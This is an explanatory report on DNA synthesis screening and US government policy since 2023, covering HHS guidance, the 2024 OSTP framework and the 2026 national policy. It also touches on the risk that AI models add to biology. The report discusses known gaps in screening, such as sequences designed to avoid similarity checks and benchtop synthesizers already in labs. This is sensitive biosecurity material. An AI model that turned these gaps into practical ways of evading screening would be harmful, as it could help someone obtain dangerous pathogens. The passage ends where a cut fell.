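# DNA synthesis screening and government coordination on biological risks from advanced AI since 2023

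## How DNA orders are screened, and why AI made it a government concern

Synthetic nucleic acid is DNA or RNA that a company builds to order from a sequence the customer sends as text, rather than copying it from an organism. Most buyers are drug companies, universities and contract research firms, which use it to develop vaccines, treatments and diagnostic tests, according to *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026). A small share of possible orders would help someone trying to make a pathogen or a toxin. In DNA synthesis screening, the seller tries to catch those orders by checking both the requested sequence and the customer before making anything.

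Companies began screening DNA orders voluntarily in the early 2000s. The US government took an interest soon afterwards but mostly only gave advice until October 2023, when an executive order on artificial intelligence identified the combination of AI and biotechnology as a pressing security risk.

### One order, from text file to vial

Suppose a university biologist needs a gene 1,500 nucleotides (letters of DNA) long. She pastes the sequence into the website of a provider, the company that will make the DNA, and enters her name, institution, address, email and phone number. The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) publishes the most useful public guide to what should happen next, the *Screening Framework Guidance for Providers and Users of Synthetic Nucleic Acids* (2023). The guidance is voluntary and companies differ in the details, but the industry's own protocol follows much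 the same steps.

The provider confirms the biologist's identity no matter what she orders. HHS also encourages the provider to check her name against the US government's consolidated list of people and firms under export restrictions.

Sequence screening comes next. The provider runs screening software, its own or an outside firm's, which compares the order with databases of known sequences. HHS's default method goes by the name Best Match. The software works along the order in windows of 200 nucleotides and finds, for each window, the most similar sequence in GenBank, the public database of the US National Institutes of Health. If that nearest relative belongs to a pathogen or toxin on one of two US control lists, the software raises a flag. (The select agents list governs who may possess, use or transfer an agent; the Commerce Control List governs exports.)

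The software repeats the comparison on proteins, since proteins carry out most of a cell's functions. Cells read DNA in triplets, each standing for one amino acid, and reading can start at three positions on either of the two strands, so every stretch of DNA has six possible translations. The software checks all six in windows of 66 amino acids, the most that 200 bases of DNA can encode.

HHS chose to look for the nearest match rather than any strong resemblance because dangerous organisms share a good deal of DNA with harmless ones, and it wanted to keep those shared stretches from setting off alarms. The drawback is that the rule ignores every match below the top one. Gerhard's *Biotechs Bolster Biosecurity to Safeguard the Future of Nucleic Acid Sequencing* reports that members of the industry consortium preferred to have a person read the whole list of matches. Expert reading takes more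 labour, which is the expensive part of screening.

A "sequence of concern" is a stretch of DNA that contributes to the harm a pathogen or toxin does, and so calls for review before anyone makes it. Which sequences qualify is not fully settled. HHS's working definition in 2023 relied on the two control lists and excluded any sequence that also occurs in an unregulated organism. HHS then urged providers to add every other sequence known to contribute to disease or toxicity "as soon as it is practical to do so", but acknowledged that a database of such sequences might not exist yet. In the meantime, each provider writes its own criteria, so two conscientious companies may well treat the same order differently.

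Secrecy complicates screening because customers regard their sequences as intellectual property, and a complete catalogue of dangerous sequences would itself be a hazard if it leaked. SecureDNA, a project that began at the MIT Media Lab in 2019, addresses both problems with free software that compares the order and the database while both are encrypted. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, which launched in 2024, offers another free tool whose code anyone can inspect. Small providers therefore don't need to build their own software, but they still need someone who can interpret a hit.

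If the biologist's gene comes from a listed bacterium because she is developing a diagnostic test for it, the software flags the order and a human expert reviews it. Under the consortium's original protocol, the expert could accept the order, accept it subject to further review of the customer, or reject it. Companies told HHS in 2020 that expert review had become a markedly larger part of the cost of making short DNA, since synthesis kept getting cheaper while the cost of employing specialists did not fall.

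The provider now screens the customer more closely, checking whether the biologist has a legitimate use for this gene as well as whether she exists. HHS suggests asking how she intends to use it and looking at her publications, grant numbers and research plan, along with her institution's approval of the work and the name of its biosafety officer. For agents on the select agents list, she may also need to show that she has registered with the federal programme. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025) advises providers to verify both the person and the institution.

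Sarah Carter, a science policy consultant whom Gerhard interviewed, considers this step almost more important than the sequence check. Companies that follow up a match nearly always find a legitimate use, she said, but the field has no solid consensus on what makes a customer or a use legitimate. The hardest part of the process is therefore judging, usually from documents, what an unfamiliar customer intends to do with the DNA.

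If the answers satisfy the provider, it makes the DNA and ships it. If they don't, HHS advises it to refuse the order and contact the weapons of mass destruction coordinator at the nearest FBI field office. Either way, the provider keeps a record of the order, the hits and the reasons for its decision for at least three years, and preferably eight.

### Why the check sits at synthesis

Genetic sequences of many pathogens have been public for decades, and no government can recall them. But a sequence can't infect anyone until someone turns it into a molecule. Commercial firms are best equipped to do this, and they already record their customers' names and addresses. Ram (2026), in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook*, calls these firms "the last checkpoint before a dangerous molecule exists", though this is true only for pathogens built from a sequence.

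The idea of screening DNA orders took hold after 2002, when Eckard Wimmer's group at Stony Brook in New York reported that it had made infectious poliovirus from synthetic DNA, without starting from live virus. The result did not especially surprise virologists, but it did surprise people working on policy, because restricting access to samples was no longer enough to keep someone from obtaining the virus. In December 2006 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel that advises the US government, recommended common screening standards and suggested tying federal research money to their use.

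Mehta and Hopkins report that researchers still regard synthesis as the key chokepoint, even after comparing it with other physical ones. The comparison they cite comes from Sentinel Bio, which has a stake in the conclusion because it funds a programme in DNA security. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) lists the programme's aims for 2030. One is for more than 80% of the companies selling synthetic DNA or benchtop synthesizers (machines that make DNA or RNA in the buyer's own laboratory) to screen both orders and customers, which suggests that the industry had not yet reached that level.

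Screening DNA orders does nothing about a pathogen taken from nature or from an existing laboratory stock. Citing the journal *Science*, *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) reports that Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins said of the newest US policy that there are many ways to alter DNA without synthesizing it from scratch. She also worried about the benchtop synthesizers already in laboratories, which the policy does not cover. Screening software that checks for similarity can also miss a harmful sequence that resembles nothing in its database.

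A counterargument is that few people could do harm with the DNA that screening blocks. A fragment of pathogen DNA is generally harmless by itself, as EBRC's *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022) notes, and doing anything dangerous with it takes skill. Some biosecurity scholars go further and argue that the main barrier is tacit knowledge, the lab skill that people learn by practice and cannot easily write down, and that cheap DNA has changed the threat less than headlines suggest. This argument carried weight for years, but it is also the one that AI challenges most.

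### From a newspaper's purchase to official guidance

On 14 June 2006 *The Guardian* reported on its front page that its science correspondent had bought a piece of the smallpox genome by mail order, delivered to his home. *Newspaper investigation highlights bioterror fears* (Morton, 2006) reports that the fragment was 78 base pairs long (a base pair is a nucleotide and its partner on the opposite strand), out of a genome of about 185,000. It came from a gene for the virus's coat, and the newspaper's advisers had altered it so that no cell could make protein from it. The seller, VH Bio of Gateshead, had not screened the sequence. It did so afterwards and still found nothing, which surprised the security specialist who had helped design the fragment to be recognisable.

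The purchase was weak evidence of danger, but it was hard to dispute that it showed anyone could order DNA without being questioned. Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist then at MIT, called the article irresponsible and feared that ill-considered regulation would push the technology into black markets. Institute for Progress' *Preventing the Misuse of DNA Synthesis* says only that the episode "may have contributed" to the government and industry response that followed. That seems about right, since some companies were already screening orders and the advisory board was already at work.

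The companies took three years to agree on a common standard. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes three unsuccessful attempts. The first was a consortium that relied on volunteers and became inactive. The second was a rival group of German firms with a code of conduct. In the third, two large manufacturers proposed replacing human review with an automatic check against a fixed list. Critics judged this check less effective than what many firms already did, and its backers withdrew the proposal within months.

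DNA2.0, GeneArt, Blue Heron, GenScript and Integrated DNA Technologies announced the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC) on 19 November 2009. Members commit to a Harmonized Screening Protocol that covers sequence screening, customer screening, record keeping, refusal and reporting of orders, and compliance with regulations. In *World's Top Gene Synthesis Companies Establish Tough Biosecurity Screening Protocol*, the consortium promised to check the complete sequence of every gene order against a shared database of regulated pathogens. That database was still being built, and members used their own in the meantime.

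The consortium revised the protocol in 2017 and again in September 2024. By then, its members made up a majority of the world market, according to *Developing a Common Global Baseline for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (Wheeler, 2024). But membership is voluntary, and companies outside the consortium are not bound by the protocol.

HHS published its own draft guidance eight days after the IGSC's announcement and the final version in October 2010. Officials chose voluntary guidance because they could update it as the science advanced and would not need to set up a regulator. They turned down requests to include short single-stranded DNA. They also rejected requests for a wider list of dangerous sequences because, they said, nobody could yet draw one up objectively. The National Academies had found that same year that scientists could not predict from a sequence alone whether an organism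 would cause disease.

In 2015 the J. Craig Venter Institute found that compliance was widespread even though it was not legally required. Its report also made a suggestion that proved influential, that a rule on where federally funded scientists could buy DNA would change the whole industry because they bought so much of the DNA sold in the United States.

In 2018, a Canadian group showed that it could build horsepox virus, a relative of smallpox with a very large genome, from synthetic DNA. Specialists had thought this infeasible. The White House began reviewing the guidance the same year. The review stalled, restarted in 2020 and ended with the revised guidance of October 2023.

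| | 2010 guidance | 2023 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Material | Double-stranded DNA | DNA and RNA, single- or double-stranded |
| Screening window | 200 nucleotides | 200 nucleotides, falling to 50 within three years |
| Sequences of concern | Those unique to regulated agents | The same, plus other sequences known to contribute to disease or toxicity, as soon as practical |
| Who should act | Providers | Providers, resellers, makers of benchtop synthesizers, research institutions and users |
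| Records | Eight years | Three years at least, eight if not too burdensome |
| Legal force | None | None |

Many summaries, including HHS's *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*, give the 2023 guidance's screening window as 50 nucleotides but omit that the guidance gave companies until October 2026 to adopt it.

### Two ways AI may matter

President Biden signed the executive order on AI on 30 October, a couple of weeks after the 2023 guidance came out. According to Gerhard, a leading concern behind the order was that AI models might make it easier for non-experts to design, synthesize and acquire dangerous material. That description covers two kinds of software with rather different effects.

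General-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots, can explain a technique and suggest why an experiment went wrong. If this help can replace some of the tacit knowledge that people gain through years of lab work, more people could make use of the DNA they order. The sequences they would want are mostly ones that biologists already know, so screening software should still flag them. But the pool of customers would change, making it more important to find out who is buying.

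Biological AI models learn mainly from DNA or protein sequences, and they predict what a sequence does or propose new ones. They probably offer less to a complete beginner, but they complicate screening because a designed sequence may do the same job as a listed one without looking much like it. HHS anticipated this problem in 2023 and encouraged providers to develop methods that predict a sequence's function. Mehta and Hopkins warn that policies built on lists may quickly become obsolete.

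In October 2023, researchers had done very little to measure uplift, meaning how much better people do with either kind of model than with the other resources they would have had. They did not test it with novices in a laboratory trial until 2025. Mehta and Hopkins write that generative AI now touches nearly every step of bioweapons development, from the first idea to dispersal, but listing where a tool might be useful does not measure uplift.

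The case for screening rests only partly on AI. Epstein and colleagues describe three camps among biosecurity experts and researchers. Some think screening requirements are largely for show, because universities and funders already supervise the laboratories that buy DNA. Others want common rules mainly to protect a useful industry, which could hardly survive a disaster traced to its products and would welcome some protection from liability. Only the third and most worried camp bases its argument on AI, saying that AI instruction and design could put a pandemic agent within reach of one malicious person. A government can adopt screening for the second camp's reasons alone, which may explain why screening has kept support in Washington under two presidents who agree on little else about AI.

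Governments have since acted in three ways. First, they have written rules for companies that sell DNA. The United States made screening a condition of federal research funding in 2024, ordered a replacement in 2025 and issued a new national policy in November 2026, while Britain published guidance and the European Union and New Zealand drafted laws. Second, governments have begun testing frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their time, for biological capability, largely through the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute. Third, they have worked to coordinate internationally, since DNA can be mailed and AI models downloaded across borders. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) points out that most countries do not require companies within their borders to screen anything.

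## The 2024 US framework and the wait for its replacement

President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, Executive Order 14110, went beyond the voluntary guidance of earlier years. It covered reporting on large AI models, with a separate threshold for models trained on biological data. It also gave federal agencies four tasks on DNA synthesis, which Epstein and colleagues describe. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) had to write a screening framework, and agencies that fund life sciences research had to make compliance with it a condition of their grants. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had to work with companies on technical specifications and on ways to check that providers met them. The Department of Homeland Security had to stress-test the system and report every year on how to improve it.

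OSTP published its Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening on 29 April 2024. It was the first federal requirement for sequence screening, although an indirect one.

### A rule for the buyer

The framework placed its requirement on federally funded customers, while DNA companies still had no legal duty to screen their orders (OSTP, 2024). Scientists spending federal life sciences money on synthetic DNA or RNA would have to buy it from a provider that had declared that it followed the framework. Each funding agency would make this a condition of its grants, under its existing legal powers.

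If the biologist ordering her 1,500-nucleotide gene has a federal grant with this condition and buys from a company that has made no declaration, she breaches the terms of her grant, but the company breaks no rule. In its announcement, OSTP (2024) wrote that the framework "recommends" that providers screen orders, while agencies "will require" grantees to buy from providers that do.

OSTP expected that companies would rather screen than lose federally funded customers, much as the J. Craig Venter Institute had suggested in 2015. The incentive also applied to foreign companies, which would need to make the same declaration to sell to American grantees. Mehta and Hopkins estimate that US buyers account for around 30–40% of worldwide synthetic DNA purchases, which would make the incentive strong, but only some of those buyers spend federal money.

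The framework covered the same materials and machines as the 2023 HHS guidance. It also named more kinds of seller, including contract research organisations, university facilities that make DNA for their own staff, and "cloud labs", which are automated laboratories that customers operate remotely through software. An agency head could grant case-by-case exceptions for health or national security reasons after consulting OSTP and the FBI.

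The 2024 framework did not cover research without federal money. Cerles, Dingus-Simmons and Casagrande (2026), in *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*, cite an estimate that such research makes up 25% of human pathogen research in the United States.

### What a provider had to do

OSTP listed six duties. The first was to attest, which meant the provider stated that it complied, with no outside check. It could post the statement on a public web page or give it to both the customer and the funding agency. In September 2024, OSTP added that someone with authority to speak for the company had to sign the statement, give a point of contact, renew the statement by 1 January each year and promise to tell customers if the company stopped complying. Twist Bioscience (2024), a large provider, promised to tell customers within 72 hours in an attestation signed by its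 chief executive.

The second duty was to screen sequences. OSTP adopted HHS's Best Match method and its 200-nucleotide window. Providers were supposed to apply any relevant standard NIST had issued.

OSTP narrowed this duty in the September revision. Providers could exempt sequences that came from a regulated organism but had no known role in disease or toxicity, and skip the legitimacy check on customers who ordered them. Epstein and colleagues consider this a significant break because the 2010 and 2023 guidance had both covered every sequence unique to a regulated agent.

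Third, providers had to screen customers. As under the HHS guidance, they had to check every customer's identity but establish legitimacy only when an order contained a sequence of concern. For those orders, they also had to confirm that the customer's institution legally existed and had some reason to work with synthetic DNA. Order forms had to include a place for customers to declare a sequence of concern. Providers also had to ask whether the customer would use the DNA or pass it on, and to assess the eventual recipient if it would be passed on.

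The fourth and fifth duties, reporting suspect orders and keeping records for at least three years, followed the HHS guidance. The sixth, information security, required providers to protect their customers' identities and designs, as well as any database of dangerous sequences they kept, particularly if it included sequences from organisms not on any control list.

Makers of benchtop synthesizers sell machines rather than sequences, so they had to verify the legitimacy of every buyer and keep track of machines that changed hands. OSTP also told them to sell their proprietary reagents only to legitimate customers, and this applied even to customers who had bought their machines before the framework existed. The reagent rule gave the framework some influence over machines already in laboratories, at least those that run only on the manufacturer's own supplies.

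### Two start dates

Agencies originally had 180 days, until 26 October 2024, to impose the condition. In the September revision, OSTP gave researchers and institutions until April 2025 to comply. A stricter second stage would follow on 13 October 2026.

| | From 26 April 2025 | From 13 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Screening window | 200 nucleotides | 50 nucleotides |
| Sequences of concern | Nearest match is a regulated pathogen or toxin | The same, plus sequences known to contribute to disease or toxicity, whatever organism they come from |
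| Several orders from one customer | No duty to consider them together | Provider considers them together |
| Benchtop synthesizers | Manufacturer checks the buyer | Manufacturer also builds sequence screening into the machine |

Shortening the screening window to 50 nucleotides was the easier change. Cerles and colleagues report that a benchmarking study of six major screening tools found that most already used 50 nucleotides as their default minimum. The eight specialists they consulted also considered 50 a practical threshold. The main objection was the cost of screening, an estimated $15 per order.

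Judging sequences by function was much harder because there was no agreed list of which ones counted. OSTP seems to have known this, since it asked providers only to "make efforts" to screen for the additional sequences and said that a group of federal agencies would review the science and provide further guidance before October 2026. Providers could meet the first stage with existing lists, but they needed the government's help for this part of the second stage.

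### The order goes, the condition stays

President Trump revoked Order 14110 in January 2025, three months before the first stage began. By then, NIST had funded the Engineering Biology Research Consortium (EBRC) to run six online workshops and a two-day meeting with providers, software developers and researchers. EBRC's *Strengthening a Safe and Secure Nucleic Acid Synthesis Ecosystem* (2025) came out the same month with a draft NIST guide to the evidence a provider could gather to support its attestation. NIST had also developed test sequences so that providers could have an independent third party confirm that their screening was good enough to attest to.

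These were drafts and prototypes. According to Epstein and colleagues, neither NIST's finished specifications and conformity checks nor Homeland Security's stress tests appeared before the revocation. The attestation was also still fairly improvised. OSTP had said it expected to coordinate a standard template, and CDC's *Proposed Data Collection Submitted for Public Comment and Recommendations* (2024) had invited comments on such a form until 24 September 2024.

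The funding agencies appear to have carried on anyway. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the most detailed public account of what grantees had to do, reports that the Biden administration considered the agencies to have followed their instructions. It says public documents from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the Department of Energy confirm this. Scientists applying for new grants would have to comply from 26 April 2025. Each agency could set its own terms for existing grants.

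Some ordinary questions had no answer, such as whether a laboratory with both federal and private money could use the private money to buy from a provider that hadn't attested, or what happened if one person ordered DNA on behalf of another. The Center expected more clarity "on or after April 26, 2025", and it left that answer unchanged when it updated the page after that date. It advised buying everything from attesting providers, whatever the source of the money.

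On 5 May 2025, nine days after the first stage took effect, Trump signed Executive Order 14292, Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research. He kept Biden's basic mechanism, a condition on federal research money, but asked for a tougher version. He gave OSTP 90 days, until 3 August, to revise or replace the framework, and required the new version to include ways of enforcing it. He also asked for a strategy within 180 days for extending screening to research without federal funding.

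Scott Weathers of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, welcomed two features of the order in *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025). The order would hold institutions responsible for violations by their employees and grant recipients, so the consequences would extend beyond one scientist's grant, and its 180-day strategy would come with proposals for legislation. Weathers urged OSTP to approach Congress sooner than that, because a funding condition can't bind companies whose customers take no federal money.

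In July 2025, weeks before the new framework was due, the administration published *America's AI Action Plan*, its general strategy for AI. Epstein and colleagues report that screening DNA orders and customers remained a priority.

The deadline for the new framework passed without one, as did the November date for the wider strategy. Mehta and Hopkins described the framework as still pending in March 2026, and neither document had come out when Epstein and colleagues published their history in June. They wondered whether the requirement might come through NIH instead, which was partway through a year-long review of its own biosafety and biosecurity policies. NIH distributes most federal money for life sciences research, so they thought a rule from NIH alone would bring nearly all providers into compliance.

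Why it took so long is not clear. Mehta and Hopkins say that cuts to staff and budgets had stalled important biosecurity work at HHS, which would account for some of the delay, although the task belonged to OSTP. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* offers a blunter explanation, that biosecurity mostly dropped off the administration's radar. The White House finally issued a replacement on 5 November 2026, 15 months late by the count in NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*

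### What applied in the meantime

For those 15 months, well-informed people disagreed about whether the 2024 framework still existed. Epstein and colleagues wrote that Trump rescinded it in Order 14292, and ChinaTalk said the administration "nixed" it. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security found that the order did not explicitly rescind it. Cerles and colleagues wrote that it was uncertain whether anyone would implement or enforce the stages "planned" for 2025 and 2026.

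Ram (2026), a legal commentator, treated the framework as still in effect. On 2 October 2026 he wrote that in eleven days providers "must begin catching sequences that are dangerous because of what they do". He also noted that the government had not yet released the guidance meant to make this workable, which it had promised before the deadline.

The Center is probably right that the framework formally remained in place until its replacement came out. The best official evidence is *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a web page from ASPR, the preparedness office at HHS. In September 2026 the page still carried a notice that agencies "will revise or replace" the framework and that the office would update the page once the new one was available. The word "revise" suggests that the framework had not already been abolished.

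Ram is still not entirely right. "Must" was always too strong a word for providers, who had obligations only if they wanted to sell to federal grantees, and OSTP had asked them only for efforts on function. The revocation of Order 14110 did not obviously cancel clauses already in grants, because OSTP had told agencies to impose the condition under their own legal powers. But an agency that hadn't yet written the clause had little reason to start when a new framework was supposedly 90 days away. The condition most likely bound some grantees and not others, depending on the wording of each award.

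Many of the affected scientists were unsure which rules applied, and researchers told Epstein and colleagues that they were unsure even about the voluntary 2023 guidance. If the framework no longer applied, the older guidance would seem to apply again, since OSTP had never withdrawn it. But some researchers believed the framework had cancelled the guidance, which would have left them with no guidance at all. HHS kept the guidance on its website, next to the notice that the framework would change. Like the framework, the guidance set an October 2026 target for 50-nucleotide screening, so a conscientious provider had a reason, though not an obligation, to prepare for it either way.

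At least some providers kept their attestations up. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security maintained a public list of companies that had attested, so that grantees could check before they bought. As late as June 2026, the center's *Understanding and Implementing Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Policies in the US* told providers that they were "required to take 6 key actions" before serving customers with federal funding. The second stage began on 13 October 2026, and the White House replaced the whole framework 23 days later.

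### Did self-attestation raise standards?

The framework arguably gave companies a stronger reason to screen, because they risked losing customers if they ignored it, a risk they had not faced under earlier federal guidance. The IGSC revised its screening protocol in September 2024 partly to align with the framework, and the new version was stricter than OSTP's requirements on some points, such as keeping records for eight years instead of three. OSTP could also set up self-attestation quickly and at little expense, without a regulator, an inspectorate or an act of Congress, and it said from the beginning that it would explore independent audits later. On this view, self-attestation was a first step, and the later steps never came because the administration changed.

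But the attestations don't inspire much confidence. Molecular Assemblies' *Attestation to White House Nucleic Acid Screening Framework* consists of a few sentences saying that the company complies and will update the statement if anything changes. Bio-Synthesis' *Does Biosynthesis adhere to the guidelines* still has the heading "Sample Attestation Form" above the company's declaration and a disclaimer that the form is for informational purposes only, though the company says a signed version is attached. These documents show how little a company had to disclose to qualify, though they aren't evidence that either company screens badly.

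Weathers argues that relying on these statements "permitted dangerous gaps", and he wants accredited outside bodies to audit providers and place test orders with them. He doesn't measure the gaps, and he was addressing an administration that welcomed criticism of its predecessor. EBRC found that providers had "no means to measure the performance of their screening systems". This finding is more damaging because it came from a project that NIST funded and providers took part in. If it is right, even an honest company could attest only that it ran a screening process, because it couldn't know how well the process worked. The NIST test set might have fixed this, and EBRC recommended that a trusted third party run such assessments for the whole industry.

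The incentive was also weakest for small providers, which were the least likely to screen. Mehta and Hopkins write that by 2024 the major providers commonly screened their orders, while smaller ones were inconsistent. An attestation from a major provider therefore mostly recorded what it was already doing. Cerles and colleagues cite an estimate that only 15% of the world's synthetic DNA providers screen orders for sequences of concern. This is compatible with the IGSC's claim to cover most of the market, because a few large companies make most of the DNA, but it leaves many small providers that don't screen. Those with no federally funded customers had nothing to lose by ignoring the framework.

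The framework can fairly be called unenforceable against providers. OSTP specified no penalty for a false attestation, and Epstein and colleagues found that nobody established a formal method of verifying compliance while the framework was the governing policy. The description fits grantees less well, since an agency can enforce the terms of its own grants. But a grantee met those terms by buying from a company that had attested, and a company with poor screening could sign the same statement as one with good screening. The scientist placing the order had no way to tell them apart.

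## The 2026 US national policy on synthesis screening

On 5 November 2026 the White House replaced the 2024 framework with the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening (NSTM-6). Compliance is still a condition of federal research funding, but a company can no longer qualify just by vouching for itself. Grantees will have to buy from companies on a government list, and to get on the list a company must use screening software that NIST has verified.

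The policy takes effect in phases. 王, citing a report in *Science*, says the phase-in lasts 340 days, which would end on 11 October 2027 if counted from the day of issue. NTI also expects the policy to be in full force that month.

### Who has to buy from the list

The policy requires recipients and subrecipients of federal life sciences funding to buy synthetic DNA, synthetic RNA and benchtop synthesizers only from "Adherent Suppliers". A subrecipient gets its federal money through another institution, as a hospital does when it runs part of a university's grant. The policy uses "supplier" to mean a provider, including a manufacturer of benchtop synthesizers.

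CITI Program, a company that trains research institutions' staff in compliance, describes the duty in much the same way in its guide for those institutions, *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. On this wording, the duty depends on who the buyer is, regardless of which account pays. That would settle the old question about laboratories with both federal and private money, because they couldn't use the private money to buy elsewhere.

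A strict reading of the wording would cover university departments that have never had federal money, because the legal recipient of a federal grant is usually the university. This may be broader than anyone intends, and funding agencies will probably have to settle the scope when they write the grant terms.

### What a supplier has to do

To qualify, a supplier has to send orders of 50 nucleotides or more to a NIST-verified "Screener", the policy's term for whoever runs the screening software. It also has to verify its customers, report flagged orders and keep its records for at least eight years. Members of the IGSC already keep records for eight years, so the record-keeping requirement will add little work for the biggest companies. HHS, working with the Department of Agriculture, will publish the list of qualifying suppliers.

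CITI Program explains that providers, manufacturers and outside vendors can meet the requirements "individually or jointly". This should help small providers that can't afford their own specialists, and it gives screening firms a new market. A few months earlier, Mehta and Hopkins had recommended expanding the American third-party screening industry, though they also warned about regulatory capture, the risk that an industry gains too much influence over its own rules.

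NTI and CITI Program differ slightly on which orders a supplier must screen. NTI writes that suppliers must screen "every order" of 50 nucleotides or more, but later adds that nothing requires a company with both federal and private customers to screen all their orders. CITI Program refers to "applicable orders". The most likely reading is that a supplier must screen every order from a buyer the policy covers, but need not screen the rest.

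The bigger change is that NIST will now judge whether screening is good enough. Under the 2024 framework, as the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security told providers, a company could pick any commercial, open-source or in-house software and apply NIST's standards "where available". NIST never finished those standards, so each company decided for itself whether its software was adequate. Under the new policy, NIST will verify the screeners and red-team both screeners and suppliers, testing them as an adversary might. Testing the suppliers matters because a company can have good software and still approve flagged orders without proper review.

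NIST will also maintain the list of sequences of concern and the algorithm for identifying them, so providers will no longer write their own criteria. Anything NIST leaves out will therefore be missing from every provider's screening. NIST has to decide how much of the list to share outside the government.

| | 2024 framework | 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Purchases by federally funded life sciences researchers | Purchases by recipients and subrecipients of federal life sciences funding |
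| Verification | Provider's own statement | NIST verifies screeners and tests suppliers; HHS and the Department of Agriculture publish a list |
| Reporting | Provider reports orders that may be illegitimate | Screener reports flagged orders; supplier reports concerns it can't resolve |
| Penalties | None specified for a false statement; agencies could enforce grant terms | False Claims Act, loss of funding, up to five years' ineligibility |

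The new reporting rule could substantially change which orders are reported to federal authorities. Under the old framework, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *key policies*, providers reported potentially illegitimate orders, so a person had usually reviewed the order and found it suspicious. Under the new policy, verified screeners will report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI, while suppliers will report orders when they can't resolve the concerns. If screeners report every flag, most reports will concern scientists doing ordinary work, since nearly all matches turn out to have a legitimate use.

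Reporting matches to federal officials could still be useful, because they could notice a pattern across several companies that no single company would see. But they would need enough staff to read the reports, and researchers who work on dangerous pathogens would appear in them repeatedly. NIST is supposed to standardise the timelines and procedures for reporting, and how well the system works will depend largely on whether it asks for every raw match or only those that remain after an initial review.

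### Benchtop synthesizers

The new policy requires benchtop synthesizers to block any job that a verified screener has not authorised, because no supplier sees what these machines make. Manufacturers can allow limited offline use under conditions that NIST has verified.

NTI counts this among the policy's main strengths and writes that the 2024 framework covered only the sale of machines. That slightly understates the framework's scope, because its second stage also directed manufacturers to build sequence screening into new machines. But that stage, which had barely begun when the White House replaced it, left manufacturers to judge their own screening, so bringing in an outside screener is a real improvement.

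The new rule doesn't cover machines already in laboratories, which is one of Gigi Gronvall's objections. The White House encourages manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buy-backs but doesn't require them to. The 2024 framework gave the government some influence over older machines by limiting reagent sales. NTI's summary of the new benchtop rules includes no similar limits. If they have been dropped, the government now has less influence over existing machines.

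### Penalties

The policy ties compliance to federal payment decisions under the False Claims Act, the main law against defrauding the US government. Anyone who knowingly makes a false claim for federal money owes three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each claim. "Knowingly" includes reckless disregard for the truth, so a university can be liable even if it deliberately avoids learning where its laboratories buy their DNA.

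The False Claims Act covers a falsehood only if it is material, meaning that it could influence the government's decision to pay. A university that had broken an obscure grant condition might argue that the government would not have withheld money over it. The White House has made that argument much harder by linking compliance to payment in advance. The Act also lets private individuals sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of what it recovers, which gives a laboratory manager who knows about a false certification a reason to report it.

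Violations can also bring an immediate loss of funding and up to five years' ineligibility for more, and a single researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. Some American universities receive hundreds of millions of dollars a year in federal life sciences grants, and an agency seems unlikely to cut one off for five years because a postdoc ordered DNA from the wrong supplier. But the threat may be enough, because a university's lawyers will probably respond to the maximum penalty by telling the purchasing office to block every supplier that isn't on the list.

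These penalties fall mainly on buyers. A supplier with poor screening could lose its place on the list and the customers that come with it. A supplier that lied to get listed might also be liable under the False Claims Act, which covers those who cause others to make false claims as well as those who make them, but a court would have to decide that.

### What NIST has to deliver

Almost everything in the policy depends on work that NIST must do first. The agency must write the standards for screening and for verification, then verify the screeners. It must also maintain the list and the algorithm for sequences of concern, run the red-team tests, standardise reporting and verify the conditions for offline use of benchtop machines.

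These jobs have to be done in order. NIST needs a standard before it can verify screeners, and suppliers can't qualify until they have a verified screener to send orders to. HHS then needs enough companies on its list for thousands of laboratories to keep buying DNA without long delays. The policy takes full effect in October 2027, so the standards have to be ready well before then, probably by that spring or early summer.

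The precedent isn't encouraging. NIST had nearly 15 months for a smaller job under President Biden's AI order and produced only drafts and prototypes. But those drafts give it a head start. The work described in NIST's *Biosecurity for Synthetic Nucleic Acid Sequences* was under way before the policy came out, the agency already has test sequences, and Mehta and Hopkins considered its benchmarks mature enough to be the basis for enforceable requirements.

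Funding is the policy's weakest point. NTI quotes the policy as making NIST's duties "subject to the availability of funding", and 王 reports that the White House assigned the work without enough money. Drew Endy, now at Stanford, told *Science* that NIST has a great deal to do in a very short time and may not get the funds.

If NIST runs late, the White House will have to postpone the buying rule, let grantees use unverified suppliers, or go ahead with a handful of approved companies, which might raise prices and waiting times. Sentinel Bio, a funder with a DNA security programme, would also count higher prices and longer waits as a failure. Its 2030 targets, which Monrad and colleagues restated the day after the policy came out, include keeping genetic material cheap and easy to get for legitimate customers.

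Another of those targets is for 90% of providers to identify sequences of concern correctly in realistic red-team tests. If NIST publishes even summary results, it will be clearer how far providers are from that target. Sentinel Bio also wants policies to leave a bad actor unsure which providers might let an order through. A public list of approved suppliers works against that aim, but grantees would find it hard to comply without one.

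### The same gene ordered three ways

Suppose it is November 2027 and the policy is in full force. The biologist from earlier again wants the 1,500-nucleotide gene from a listed bacterium for a diagnostic test, and her university has federal life sciences grants.

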